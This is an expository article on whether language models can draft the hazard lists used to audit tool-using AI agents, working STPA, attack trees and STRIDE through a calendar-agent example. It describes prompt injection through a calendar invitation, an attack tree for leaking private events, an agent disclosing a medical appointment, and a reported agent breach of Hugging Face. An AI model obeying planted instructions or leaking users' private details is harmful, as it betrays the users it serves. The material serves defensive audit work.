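# Can language models be trusted to list the hazards of the AI agents they help audit?

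## How the hazards of a tool-using agent are listed before an audit

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps by calling tools such as email, databases or code execution. At each step the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and the result of any call is added to its input for the next step. Companies use these agents to handle customer requests, write software and analyse business data. Because an agent can send a message or delete a record, its mistakes can do damage before anyone has read its output. An audit is an organised attempt to find those mistakes before they do harm. The auditors set up situations, run the agent in them and check what it does.

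No audit covers every situation, so auditors start from a list of the hazards and threats they plan to test, called the threat scope. A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system wants to avoid, such as the disclosure of private data. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to a loss, with or without an attacker. A threat, in computer security, usually involves a person who wants the bad outcome. Certification of agents follows the same order. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the process under AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, starts from the documented use case, moves on to identifying risks, and ends with monitoring in production.

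Omitting a hazard from the list is a worse error than including one that doesn't apply. If the scope for an email agent includes an attack on a payment system that the agent cannot reach, a reviewer who knows the agent will strike it out, and at worst the auditors waste an afternoon testing for it. If a hazard is missing, the reviewer has no entry to question and nobody writes a test for it, so the finished audit looks the same as it would if the agent had passed.

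Both kinds of error appear in the documentation of *STRIDE GPT*, an open-source tool that drafts lists of threats with a language model. An earlier version gave its planning model an alphabetical sample of a program's files. On a test application from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, directories early in the alphabet filled the sample, so the plan left out two of the application's six services. The run still ended with the status "complete". The model had little chance to notice the omission because the surrounding software had shown it no files from those services. By contrast, when the model quotes code as evidence for a threat and the tool cannot find that code on disk, the tool keeps the threat in its report and marks the quotation as unverified so that a reader can judge it. The developer has since fixed the sampling, but finding the error required knowing that the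 application had six services.

### Where language models enter the work

With STRIDE GPT, the model writes the entries in the hazard list. The user either tells the tool what type of application it is, how people log in, whether it faces the internet and whether it handles sensitive data, or points the tool at a codebase. For a codebase, a planning step divides the code into subsystems, the model explores each one with file-reading tools, and a last pass looks for threats that span several subsystems. The tool can also produce attack trees, suggested countermeasures and test cases in Gherkin, a structured plain-language format for software tests. If a team adopts those test cases unchanged, the model's output determines what the team tests.

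Since version 0.15 the tool has had a setting for agents. The model receives OWASP's list of the ten main risks of agentic applications, checks the user's description for patterns such as persistent memory or several cooperating agents, and adds the threats that go with each pattern. If the user forgets to mention one of the agent's tools, the analysis therefore leaves out both that component and any pattern it would have revealed.

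With Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, people write seed instructions, short plain-language descriptions of a situation or behaviour to investigate. An auditor model turns each seed into a scenario and plays it out with the target, the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation of the current version, includes an example seed about flattery toward a user in a manic episode. From that one paragraph, the auditor model invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and holds a long conversation with the target. If the target resists, the auditor model can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

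Anthropic ran the first release of Petri on 14 models with 111 seed scenarios, which it conceded were too few to explore many edge cases. *Petri 2.0* (2026), published in January, added 70 more, for a total of 181. Two auditor models each tested every target model on all 181 seeds, which produced 362 transcripts per target. The second auditor gives each seed another chance to expose a failure but adds no seeds. To find new ones, Anthropic recommends brainstorming widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. Seed authors then drop ideas that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to tell them much, and they can lose a good idea at this stage too.

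Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Petri now comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions on which the judge model can score a transcript. Like the list of seeds, the list of dimensions can be incomplete, so a scenario may provoke a harmful act that no dimension covers.

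So in Petri, gaps in the scope come mostly from the people who write the seeds, although the auditor model decides which tools and events a scenario contains. In STRIDE GPT, the model itself can introduce them. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a platform meant to automate the whole process for agents, in which vision-language models read an architecture diagram and a reasoning model completes the threat analysis.

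### A calendar agent that leaks without an attacker

A small example makes it easier to see what a threat scope should contain. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent whose only job is to resolve scheduling conflicts after each edit to a user's calendar. It has three tools:

- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
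- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent finds that it clashes with a work meeting with Bob and offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the people concerned and reveals the medical appointment to colleagues.

The harm came from combining a calendar tool that returns every detail with a mail tool that sends messages to other people. The agent took a detail from the calendar and put it in a message. There was no attacker, both tools did what the agent asked, and the agent did its job of resolving the conflict and telling people.

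Doshi and colleagues point out that a developer would install a second model to check outgoing mail for sensitive content only after anticipating the problem. Even then, the checking model might fail to infer from an appointment's title that the appointment is sensitive, or might block harmless mail. The developer has to think of a hazard before choosing any defence against it, and structured methods exist to help developers do this.

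### STPA, worked on the calendar agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where analysts use it on aircraft, cars and medical equipment. With older methods, analysts mostly look for components that might fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every component does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal for such sensors. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that in AI systems, too, every part of a control loop can operate properly and the system can still reach a loss, as in the case of the leaked appointment.

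The method has four steps. In the first, the analyst names the losses and the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise starting from the stakeholders, asking what each of them values and turning each value into a loss. Doshi and colleagues do this for the calendar agent. The user values privacy, so one loss is the leakage of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. A third follows from their remark that the agent could overwrite or delete critical events:

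- L-1: private information about the user leaks.
- L-2: attendees learn of a change too late.
- L-3: the user loses an important event or meeting.

A hazard, in the handbook's stricter wording, is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. It should lie within what the designers can control. They cannot control whether Bob reads an email or whom he tells; they can control what the email contains. Hazards for this agent might read:

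- H-1: a message contains event details that its recipient has no right to see [L-1].
- H-2: attendees hold wrong information about the time of an event [L-2].
- H-3: the calendar differs from what the user agreed to [L-3].

The handbook recommends keeping this list short, usually no more than seven to ten entries, and not naming any component or cause in it. "The model misreads a title" would be a poor entry because it names one cause and draws attention away from the others.

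In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For the calendar agent, the user is at the top and controls the agent by editing the calendar and by approving or refusing its proposals. The agent controls the schedule below it with two actions, `update_event` and `send_email`. The schedule here means both the calendar entries and what the attendees believe about them. Feedback travels upward. The agent gets the calendar's contents through `list_events`, and the user learns what the agent intends to do from its questions.

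Leveson and Thomas observe that the drawing alone can expose flaws, such as a controller that must decide without the information it needs. For example, in the exchange about Bob's meeting, the user consents to a new time, but a diagram of the exchange has no arrow that returns the draft email to the user before it goes out. The user is the only person who knows that the appointment is private, and so cannot stop the message from revealing it. The diagram also has no arrow through which the agent could learn whether Bob has received and understood the message.

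The third step produces the unsafe control actions, or UCAs. A UCA is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context. It has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and a link to the hazard. There are four types, and the analyst tries each of them on every control action in the diagram. For `send_email` the result could look like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
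|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not send an email to an attendee after moving an event that the attendee plans to join. | H-2 |
| Provided | The agent sends colleagues an email that names the user's medical appointment when it explains why a meeting has moved. | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent sends an email with the new time before `update_event` has succeeded. | H-2 |
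| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent stops sending a series of notifications when only three of eight attendees have received one. | H-2 |

Leveson and Thomas reserve the fourth type, in the last row, for actions that have a duration, such as braking. A single email has no duration, so a strict analyst would write "not applicable" in that cell. The type applies only if the analyst treats the notifications for one change as a continuing action. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to review every "not applicable". That review matters here because an analyst who thinks of `send_email` as one message to one person may miss the five attendees who were never notified.

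The second type is also worth checking more than once. For actions that carry parameters, analysts following the handbook check whether the amount could be excessive or insufficient and whether the direction could be wrong. An email is excessive if it holds more detail than the recipient needs, insufficient if it omits the new time, and misdirected if it goes to the wrong Bob. Checking `update_event` the same way adds more entries, most of them under H-3. The user is also a controller and can approve a move based on an incomplete question.

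Models can already draft all of this. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action (UCA). The model must fill each slot with a UCA or give a reason why none applies. But the model still writes the losses, hazards and control structure as free-form text, and if it leaves an action out of the control structure, the code creates no slot for that action.

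The fourth step asks for loss scenarios, which explain how a UCA could come about or how a correct action could still go wrong as it is carried out. In the second row of the table, `list_events` returns the full title of every event without marking the private ones. The Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting agents to tools, provides for only minimal and optional labels, as Doshi and colleagues note, so the agent can't reliably tell which events are private. Its instructions are to notify attendees and be helpful, so it mentions the appointment as the reason for the change. In a scenario of the second kind, the agent writes a correct email to the meeting's address, but that address is a mailing list for the whole department.

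Analysts add attackers to basic STPA at this point by asking how an adversary could cause the same flaw or tamper with the same information. For the calendar agent, an outsider could send an invitation whose description contains an instruction, such as to email the week's events to a given address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting text in data so that a model will obey it as a command. Doshi and colleagues mention a real case on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them.

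A scenario of this kind is concrete enough to test. The auditors fill a calendar with private appointments, some with plain titles and some with suggestive ones, schedule a work meeting that conflicts with each, and read the emails the agent sends. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from their analysis: notifications must include only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly notify all other attendees of every update. An agent that never sends emails satisfies the first requirement but violates the second, so it would pass an audit that listed only privacy hazards.

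STPA still leaves much to the analyst's judgement. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to a coding agent inside an AI company and warned that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and identify different hazards.

### An attack tree for the same agent

Security analysts often start with what an attacker wants. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a diagram for this, with the attacker's goal at the root and ways to reach it on the branches below. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of those under an AND node. Schneier's example is a safe, which a thief can open by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the door or arranging beforehand for it to be installed badly.

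For the calendar agent, let the goal be that private event details reach an outsider, meaning anyone who does not take part in the event. A small tree could look like this:

```
Private event details reach an outsider (OR)
|
+-- 1. The agent sends them on an attacker's orders (AND)
|      +-- 1.1 Get text into the calendar through an invitation
|      +-- 1.2 Word it so that the agent lists events and emails them
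|
+-- 2. The agent reveals them in a routine notice (AND)
|      +-- 2.1 Book a meeting that clashes with a private event
|      +-- 2.2 Receive a notice that gives the event as the reason
|
+-- 3. The attacker gets them without the agent (OR)
       +-- 3.1 Steal the user's calendar password
       +-- 3.2 Persuade a participant to pass them on
```

The tree also supports simple arithmetic. If each leaf has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node as much as all its branches together:

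cost(OR) = min(c₁, …, cₙ)  cost(AND) = c₁ + … + cₙ

Suppose, using invented figures, that leaf 1.1 takes 1 hour of effort and leaf 1.2 takes 8, leaf 2.1 takes 2 and leaf 2.2 takes none, and leaf 3.1 takes 20 and leaf 3.2 takes 5. The three branches then take 9, 2 and 5 hours, and the root takes 2. The easiest attack is to ask for a meeting and wait for the apology. If the developer strips reasons from all notices, leaf 2.2 becomes impossible and the root rises to 5 hours, the time it takes to talk to a participant. More work on the agent's notices would not raise it further.

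The calculation covers only the branches that somebody drew. Schneier advises thinking of all the attacks on each goal, repeating this down the tree, and then giving the tree to someone else to extend, over months if necessary. He adds that you may always have forgotten an attack. The second branch of this tree is the easiest to forget because it involves no break-in or trick. An analyst would probably include it only after hearing what happened with Bob.

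The choice of root matters as much. A tree with this goal at its root omits the attendee who never learns that a meeting has moved. A second tree could start from "attendees miss the meeting", but an analyst who asks what attackers want has little reason to draw it.

### STRIDE, briefly

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft with six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties and the flows between them. They then check each element for the relevant kinds of threat. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) gives the example of checking data stores for information disclosure. Microsoft used to have its engineers brainstorm from the diagram, but found that they did much better with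 some structure.

The checklist quickly produces a respectable set of hazards for the calendar agent. Someone poses as the user and gives the agent orders (spoofing). An intruder alters events (tampering). The user denies having approved a change, and no log shows whether they did (repudiation). A flood of conflicting invitations keeps the agent too busy to serve its user (denial of service). Text in an invitation gets the agent to do something the sender doesn't have permission to do (elevation of privilege).

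Microsoft defines tampering as malicious modification and spoofing as illegal use of another person's credentials, so both require a wrongdoer. Its definition of information disclosure requires only exposure to people who are not supposed to have access. The email to Bob's colleagues fits that definition, although an analyst who has been thinking about intruders may not read it that way. In its 2026 guidance on AI systems, Microsoft acknowledges that threat modelling has always concentrated on motivated adversaries and asks teams to cover accidents as well. *ASTRIDE* goes further and calls STRIDE poorly equipped for the attack surfaces of agents, so its platform adds AI-specific threats.

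### What each method brings out

Six hazards of the calendar agent show how the three methods differ. The entries describe what an ordinary analyst would find with each method, though a determined analyst could find all six hazards with any of them.

| Hazard | STPA | Attack tree for the leak | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine email names a private appointment | Yes, as an action that is unsafe when provided | Only if the analyst counts routine notices as a route | Yes, under information disclosure |
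| An attendee never hears of a change | Yes, as an action not provided | No, outside the goal | No clear category |
| A notice goes out before the update succeeds | Yes, as an action in the wrong order | No, outside the goal | No clear category |
| An invitation carries a planted instruction | Only if the analyst asks about adversaries in step four | Yes, branch 1 | Yes, under elevation of privilege |
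| A thief uses the user's calendar password | Easy to overlook, since the agent takes no action | Yes, branch 3 | Yes, under spoofing |
| The user disputes an approval and no log exists | Easy to overlook, unless a loss mentions accountability | No, outside the goal | Yes, under repudiation |

An audit team that used only STRIDE would probably test for stolen passwords and skip late notices, while a team that used only STPA might do the reverse. The choice of method also affects a list drafted by a model, because the prompt usually names one. STRIDE GPT's prompt specifies six categories of threat, so the model may leave out a hazard that fits none of them.

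### Recall, systematic omission and automation bias

Recall is the usual measure of how much a list contains. It is the share of the hazards in a reference list that an analysis finds:

recall = (hazards in the reference list that the analysis found) / (all hazards in the reference list)

If the six rows above serve as the reference list, an analyst who finds the four hazards that STRIDE covers has a recall of 4/6, or 0.67. Wrong entries do not lower recall, and neither does missing a seventh hazard that the people who wrote the list did not think of. A recall of 1 therefore means only that the analyst found every hazard those people listed.

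A systematic omission is a kind of hazard that is missed repeatedly across runs, prompts or models, rather than by chance. If a model overlooks a hazard in 30 percent of its runs, independently each time, three runs will all overlook it in only 2.7 percent of cases (0.3³), so repeating the run will usually catch it. But if the model omits late notices because its checklist has no heading for them, later runs will probably omit them too. Recall from a single run doesn't show whether an omission is random or systematic.

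Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated aid's output and overlook what the aid does not flag. With a threat scope, the harm comes from overlooking the threats it omits. This matters most in serial review, where the model writes the list first and people then check it. A reviewer who receives four well-worded threats to the calendar agent can examine each one carefully and still never ask how Bob will find out that his meeting has moved.

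## Three views on trusting a model's hazard list

Writers disagree about whether the reviewer should start from a model's list at all. Some think a model can write the draft, as long as it follows a method that covers every case and an engineer judges the result. Sceptics expect the draft to omit hazards without anyone noticing. Others think the model matters less than the order of work, including who drafts first and who has read whose list. Some writers hold parts of more than one view. Most come from safety engineering, which deals with systems like cars, power grids and robots.

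### The case for letting a model write the draft

An analyst can know a field's standards and still forget some of them while working on a particular system. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) suggested that language models could help. They sorted risks by whether the analysts know of them and whether the model can identify them. A model trained on the general literature can remind analysts of well-documented risks they overlooked, and analysts can add risks that are too new, or too specific to one application, for the model to identify. Qi, Zhao and colleagues hoped that people and models together would reduce the number of risks that both miss.

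The calendar agent has risks of both kinds. A model would readily list planted instructions in invitations as a hazard, because security researchers have written so much about prompt injection. It would have no information that a meeting's address is a mailing list for the whole department unless someone supplied it.

Qi and colleagues also complained that STPA depends on the opinions of whoever carries it out, which can make the results inconsistent or biased. They concluded from early experiments with ChatGPT that experts working closely with a model may outperform experts alone, but that the model was inadequate without experts.

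Lists drawn up with established methods have gaps too. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* compared three threat-modelling methods on a system that uses generative AI. The methods did best on threats to a model's inputs and data, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. They gave limited support for several of OWASP's risk categories, particularly agentic behaviour, exposure of the system's instructions, and other software's unsafe use of generated output. According to Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, people also failed to foresee most of the behaviours behind a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face.

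Another attraction is that models can write tests quickly. With Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, a researcher describes a behaviour and a model writes the scenarios that test for it, including the situation, the simulated user and the target's instructions. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) produced tests for four behaviours in only a few days, with 100 conversations in each set. Bloom saves work on writing the scenarios, but a person still chooses which hazards to test for.

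A more ambitious plan is to automate the writing of Petri's seed instructions, which users still supply. Writing seeds by hand takes experts' time, and the seeds reflect what those experts already suspected. An evolutionary search could replace this work. A model would propose seeds, Petri would run them, and a program would keep the ones that expose a failure, vary and combine them, and give extra credit for rare behaviours. The search could run far longer than a team can brainstorm and might reach situations that no person would have written. But Petri's judge would supply the score that guides the search, so a seed would get no credit for exposing a harm outside the dimensions the judge scores.

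*SIGMA* (2026) describes a simpler way to get a wide range of seeds. A model writes scenarios across a grid of 12 domains and three sources of trouble: malicious users, malicious environments and misaligned models. The same model criticises the candidates in separate calls, and a filter removes duplicates within each of the 36 cells. The scenarios are meant for building training tasks, but an audit team could use the same grid, though it would get no scenarios for domains the grid leaves out.

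Supporters expect structured methods to make the model more thorough than an open request for hazards, which lets it stop whenever its answer looks long enough. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that models can contribute more feasibly when analysts split the work into defined sub-tasks and link each result to the one before in a record that can be checked later. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) hypothesises that models suit rule-based analyses of this kind and could take over repetitive parts that tire engineers. In the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, the model suggests a broad range of hazards, ordinary code makes sure that it addresses every slot, and the engineer applies judgement.

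Most of these authors don't claim that the result is complete. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have independently scored their tool's analyses, and that the tool can still miss failures specific to a field. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a warning by Graydon and Lehman (2025) that using models to write safety arguments should count as experimental until research shows that it works. It adds that newer reasoning models may soon be much more reliable. *ASTRIDE* makes the stronger claim that its fully automated platform is accurate and scalable.

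### What a model may lack

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes the fullest argument against relying on such a list. A hazard analysis has no pass-or-fail check like compiling a program or running its tests. Siddique therefore divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions, which a person or a model can have to different degrees. The last column of the table applies them to the calendar agent.

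| Dimension | What it covers | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | How the system works and how failures spread through it | An update can fail after the notice has gone out |
| Standards expertise | Standards, compliance procedures and approval | OWASP's list of risks for agents |
| Operational experience | How systems fail in use, learned from debugging and incidents | Busy users approve proposals without reading them |
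| Contextual understanding | How the setting and the users change the severity of a failure | A leaked appointment may do more harm if the user's manager reads it |
| Judgment | A sense of severity and likelihood, corrected by seeing how predictions turn out | Which of forty hazards deserve a test this week |

According to Siddique, models are strong on standards and documentation and weakest on operational experience, context and judgment. For example, if a robot cares for elderly people at home, a model that has learned from general robotics literature might correctly list collisions and mechanical failures but miss the ways a person with dementia would interact with the robot.

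Siddique argues that giving the model more documents would not be enough, because people acquire these three abilities by making predictions and living with the consequences. Siddique leaves open whether an AI system could acquire something similar. The paper doesn't measure any model on the five dimensions, so the profile is a reasoned conjecture.

It may also fit agents less well than robots. A home robot's near misses often leave no record, but a tool-using agent can leave a transcript of every step, and a model can read thousands of transcripts. An audit team could also provide the missing feedback by asking the model to predict which hazards a test will confirm and then showing it the results. This would give the model some practice at judging likelihood, but only for hazards that someone had chosen to test.

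Siddique accepts that hardly anyone is strong on all five dimensions, so a model should be compared with a team of people. A compliance specialist may know a standard by heart but miss a new kind of failure. Organisations therefore combine specialists, and a model could be one of them.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, warn that automated attackers overlook harms specific to a field and might share the blind spots of the models they test. For example, the calendar agent might give a medical appointment as the reason for a change. If neither the agent nor the auditor model recognizes this as a hazard, the auditor model is unlikely to propose a test for it.

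### Do the same objections apply to people?

Siddique gives three reasons why nobody can properly benchmark safety analysis. Without a benchmark, a team cannot show that a model's hazard list is good enough. But people write hazard lists too, and we need to check whether each reason also applies to theirs.

One difficulty is that the right answer depends on context, though human analysts face the same problem. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. The movement belongs on the list in all three places, so context has more to do with rating hazards than with finding them. It affects the list itself only when it determines whether something is a hazard at all. For example, sending out an event's full title is harmless for a shared meeting room's calendar but may be a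 leak for a personal one.

Another view is that no one can verify before deployment that an analysis includes every failure that could cause harm. Incidents reveal new kinds of failure, often years later, and companies tend to keep their incident records private. The same is true of lists written by people, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A company's engineers have an advantage if they can read its records and the model can't, but the company can remove much of it by giving the model those records.

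The remaining reason is that experts legitimately disagree. Five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. Carlucci and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own STPA. Scoring against one engineer's list unfairly penalises the other four engineers as well as the model. Disagreement is useful for finding hazards, though, because five different trees are likely to cover more hazards than one. Five runs of the same model may mostly reword one another, in which case a team that replaces five engineers with five runs loses coverage.

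So the three barriers are reasons to doubt that any list is complete, whoever wrote it, but they do not show that a model's list is worse. To show that, sceptics need evidence that models keep omitting the same hazards, or omit hazards that a team of people would have found. If they are right, a popular model's blind spot could affect every audit that starts from its draft, not just the projects one engineer works on.

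### Who works first, and who sees what

Siddique concludes that the same tool can improve or degrade an analysis, depending on how people use it. The "competence shadow" of the title refers to how engineers think more narrowly after reading a model's draft analysis. The draft shapes their idea of what counts as a hazard. Checking its entries is a bounded task with visible progress, so it takes time from the open-ended search for missing hazards. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the model didn't mention may doubt it and let it go. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

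How far this happens depends on the arrangement, and Siddique compares four:

- The model drafts the list and people review it.
- People and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- People do all the safety reasoning, and the model handles formatting and cross-references to standards.
- People write their own list, then ask the model to look for gaps in it.

In Siddique's formulas, having an engineer review a model's draft scores lower than having the engineer work alone. Having the two work separately, or having the engineer write the first draft, scores higher than the engineer alone. These scores use illustrative values that nobody has measured. Qi and colleagues had already found that three ways of involving ChatGPT in the same analysis gave different results, an early sign that the arrangement matters.

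Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, reaches a similar position from a more optimistic starting point. Zhou and colleagues had tested models on laboratory safety and judged them unsafe to deploy because none passed 70 percent at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a laboratory need not rely on the model alone. Suppose a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and a model notices 70 percent. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

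(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06

The laboratory then overlooks 6 percent of hazards, compared with 20 percent for the researcher alone. A tired researcher who notices only half of them would gain more, because the share overlooked would fall from 50 percent to 15 percent.

These figures are projections, and they depend on the assumption that the model and the researcher miss hazards independently. If the model misses every hazard that the researcher misses, adding it leaves the figure at 20 percent. Radpour argues that models don't get tired or used to danger, so their errors should differ from people's. That is plausible for lapses of attention during laboratory work, but less clear for a threat scope, where both may overlook a hazard because it is unfamiliar to both. Radpour also says the most dangerous case is when people defer uncritically to a model, because their errors then become correlated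 with the model's. Letting people read the model's list first makes this more likely.

Park and colleagues measured some of these effects on an AI agent. They asked 71 students, most of them new to this kind of testing, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI aids, and the order varied between students. One aid proposed attacks, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report.

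The average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. Students also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average compared with 2.5. The number of kinds of failure they looked for barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.6, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This last result matters more for a threat scope because it concerns what the students tested for rather than how they tested.

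The suggestions had mixed effects on the students' own ideas. Twenty-four said the suggestions led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined, while six described being anchored by them. One reported writing in a similar style after using a few of the model's prompts. In the later steps, the students mostly went along with the aids. When the second aid flagged a failure, they chose the same category as the aid 96 percent of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without editing them. Some complained that the second aid flagged harmless behaviour.

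This result fits the idea that reading a model's output shapes what people do next, but the study didn't test whether the order of work matters. The students had all three aids at once, and no group wrote its own list before seeing the suggestions. Beginners with 12 minutes may also rely on a model more than professional auditors would.

The material a model is given also matters. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave an auditor model identical instructions, either alone or with a real codebase or a set of transcripts. The behaviour the auditor model provoked could depend on which of these it received. Two teams could therefore use the same model and seeds and still get different audits.

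### Where the views part

Much of the dispute depends on whether models' omissions are systematic. If they are mostly due to chance, repeated runs will catch most of them, and the case for model drafts is much stronger. Some evidence suggests that models have lasting leanings in what they write. Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for the same test and sorted the questions by slant. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A slant in political questions is quite different from a missing hazard, but the result shows that changing the model can change the mix of tests even when the task stays the same.

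Using code to make a model go through every action on a list should reduce omissions if the model would otherwise skip some. *ARGOS* (2026), which concerns robots, argues that this approach fails when behaviour follows from users' open-ended instructions. An analyst can list functions such as "navigate" and "lift", but not everything that people will ask the robot to do with them. The calendar agent's `send_email` can likewise send any text to any address. A slot for that action makes the model cover sending emails, but it may still miss the medical appointment. *ARGOS* instead proposes reasoning from combinations of attributes to find hazards that arise from several factors together.

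Even if a list always misses some hazards, a team could act sensibly if it knew roughly how many. Siddique's point about incompleteness rules out proving before deployment that the list is complete, but it doesn't rule out estimating how many hazards are missing. When two analysts work separately and find nearly the same hazards, there may be few left to find or many that neither could see, and the overlap alone cannot distinguish these cases.

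Whether the model's draft list can be trusted also depends on whether a second model or a human reviewer would catch the hazards it left out. A second model with similar training could miss the same hazards, and so could a reviewer who has just read the draft. If so, it would be safer for people to write their own list before reading the model's, but this would lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

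## What models miss when compared with safety engineers

Researchers need a second list of hazards to find what a model's list leaves out. Safety engineering is a good source, because engineers have analysed cars, chemical plants and power grids for decades and have published some of the results. Comparing the two lists can measure the model's recall, which is the share of the engineers' hazards it found, and its precision, which is the share of its own entries that are correct. Only recall shows whether something is missing, because a list of three obvious hazards can have perfect precision. Most of the studies below measured something closer to precision.

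### Early experiments with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT about a water heater. They described the heater in short sentences, named the dangerous event (water leaving the tank above 90°C), and asked yes-or-no questions built from STPA's guide phrases, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. Both had experience with STPA, and they coded every word of the 78 answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Fifty answers (64 percent) contained some useful text, and 46 (59 percent) contained something incorrect.

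ChatGPT's answers got worse as Diemert and Weber added valves and a second feedback loop to the heater. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 percent for the simplest version to 36 percent for the most complex. One answer about the most complex version included the claim that the inflow valve has no effect on the temperature of the water flowing out, which is wrong because cold water coming in cools the tank.

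None of this measures recall, because Diemert and Weber supplied the hazard and every candidate unsafe action. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events. In trial runs without that sentence, ChatGPT had raised others, such as the water freezing in the tank. Someone drawing up a threat scope would have been most interested in those additions.

Qi and colleagues came closer to measuring recall. They checked whether ChatGPT produced the same unsafe control actions (UCAs) as two published expert analyses, one of a car's automatic emergency brake and one of a system that manages electricity demand. When they asked for the whole analysis in one short request, ChatGPT added some new UCAs but missed some of the experts'. When they took it through STPA one step at a time, it found all of the experts' UCAs and more, even without feedback on its answers. It did best when experts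 studied each answer before asking the next question, although the list then also reflected the experts' own knowledge.

Full recall is less impressive when the reference is short. The published analysis of the brake command lists four unsafe control actions, one for each of STPA's four types, so a model that works through the types will find them without much insight into brakes.

Qi and colleagues also tried three kinds of prompt on 38 control actions in the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out the parts of a UCA yielded on average 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action than a general prompt that cast ChatGPT as a safety expert, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A larger share of the UCAs listed under the more detailed prompt were correct, so a team that judged the two prompts by precision would have picked the one that yielded fewer correct UCAs.

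Siddique cites a later study by Charalampidou and colleagues (2024), in which experts had to correct about half of the UCAs that ChatGPT-4 generated. This figure again measures the quality of the UCAs the model listed, not how many it missed.

Thomas (2024), who co-wrote the STPA handbook, had heard of teams already applying ChatGPT to safety-critical systems but could find no careful study of its strengths and limitations. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas gave ChatGPT the handbook and had it analyse a generic satellite.

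Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without help and also use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's, but both models failed to use systems thinking or to follow up on their own earlier outputs. Failing to follow up is serious in STPA because each step builds on the one before, so a model that ignores the control structure it drew misses the hazards that structure should have exposed.

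### HAZOP worksheets that look right

Chemical plants mostly use a different method, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of experts works through a drawing of the plant's pipes and instruments. According to the trade magazine Refining India (2025), the team applies a guide word to a property of the process to define a deviation, then identifies its causes and consequences, notes the existing safeguards and suggests more. For example, applying the guide word "no" to the flow in a cooling line gives the deviation "no flow". The cause might be a closed valve, the consequence an overheated reactor and the safeguard a temperature alarm.

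The guide words also work on the calendar agent. We can apply "no" and "more" to its notices to find two hazards: an attendee is never told of a change, or an email reveals a medical appointment.

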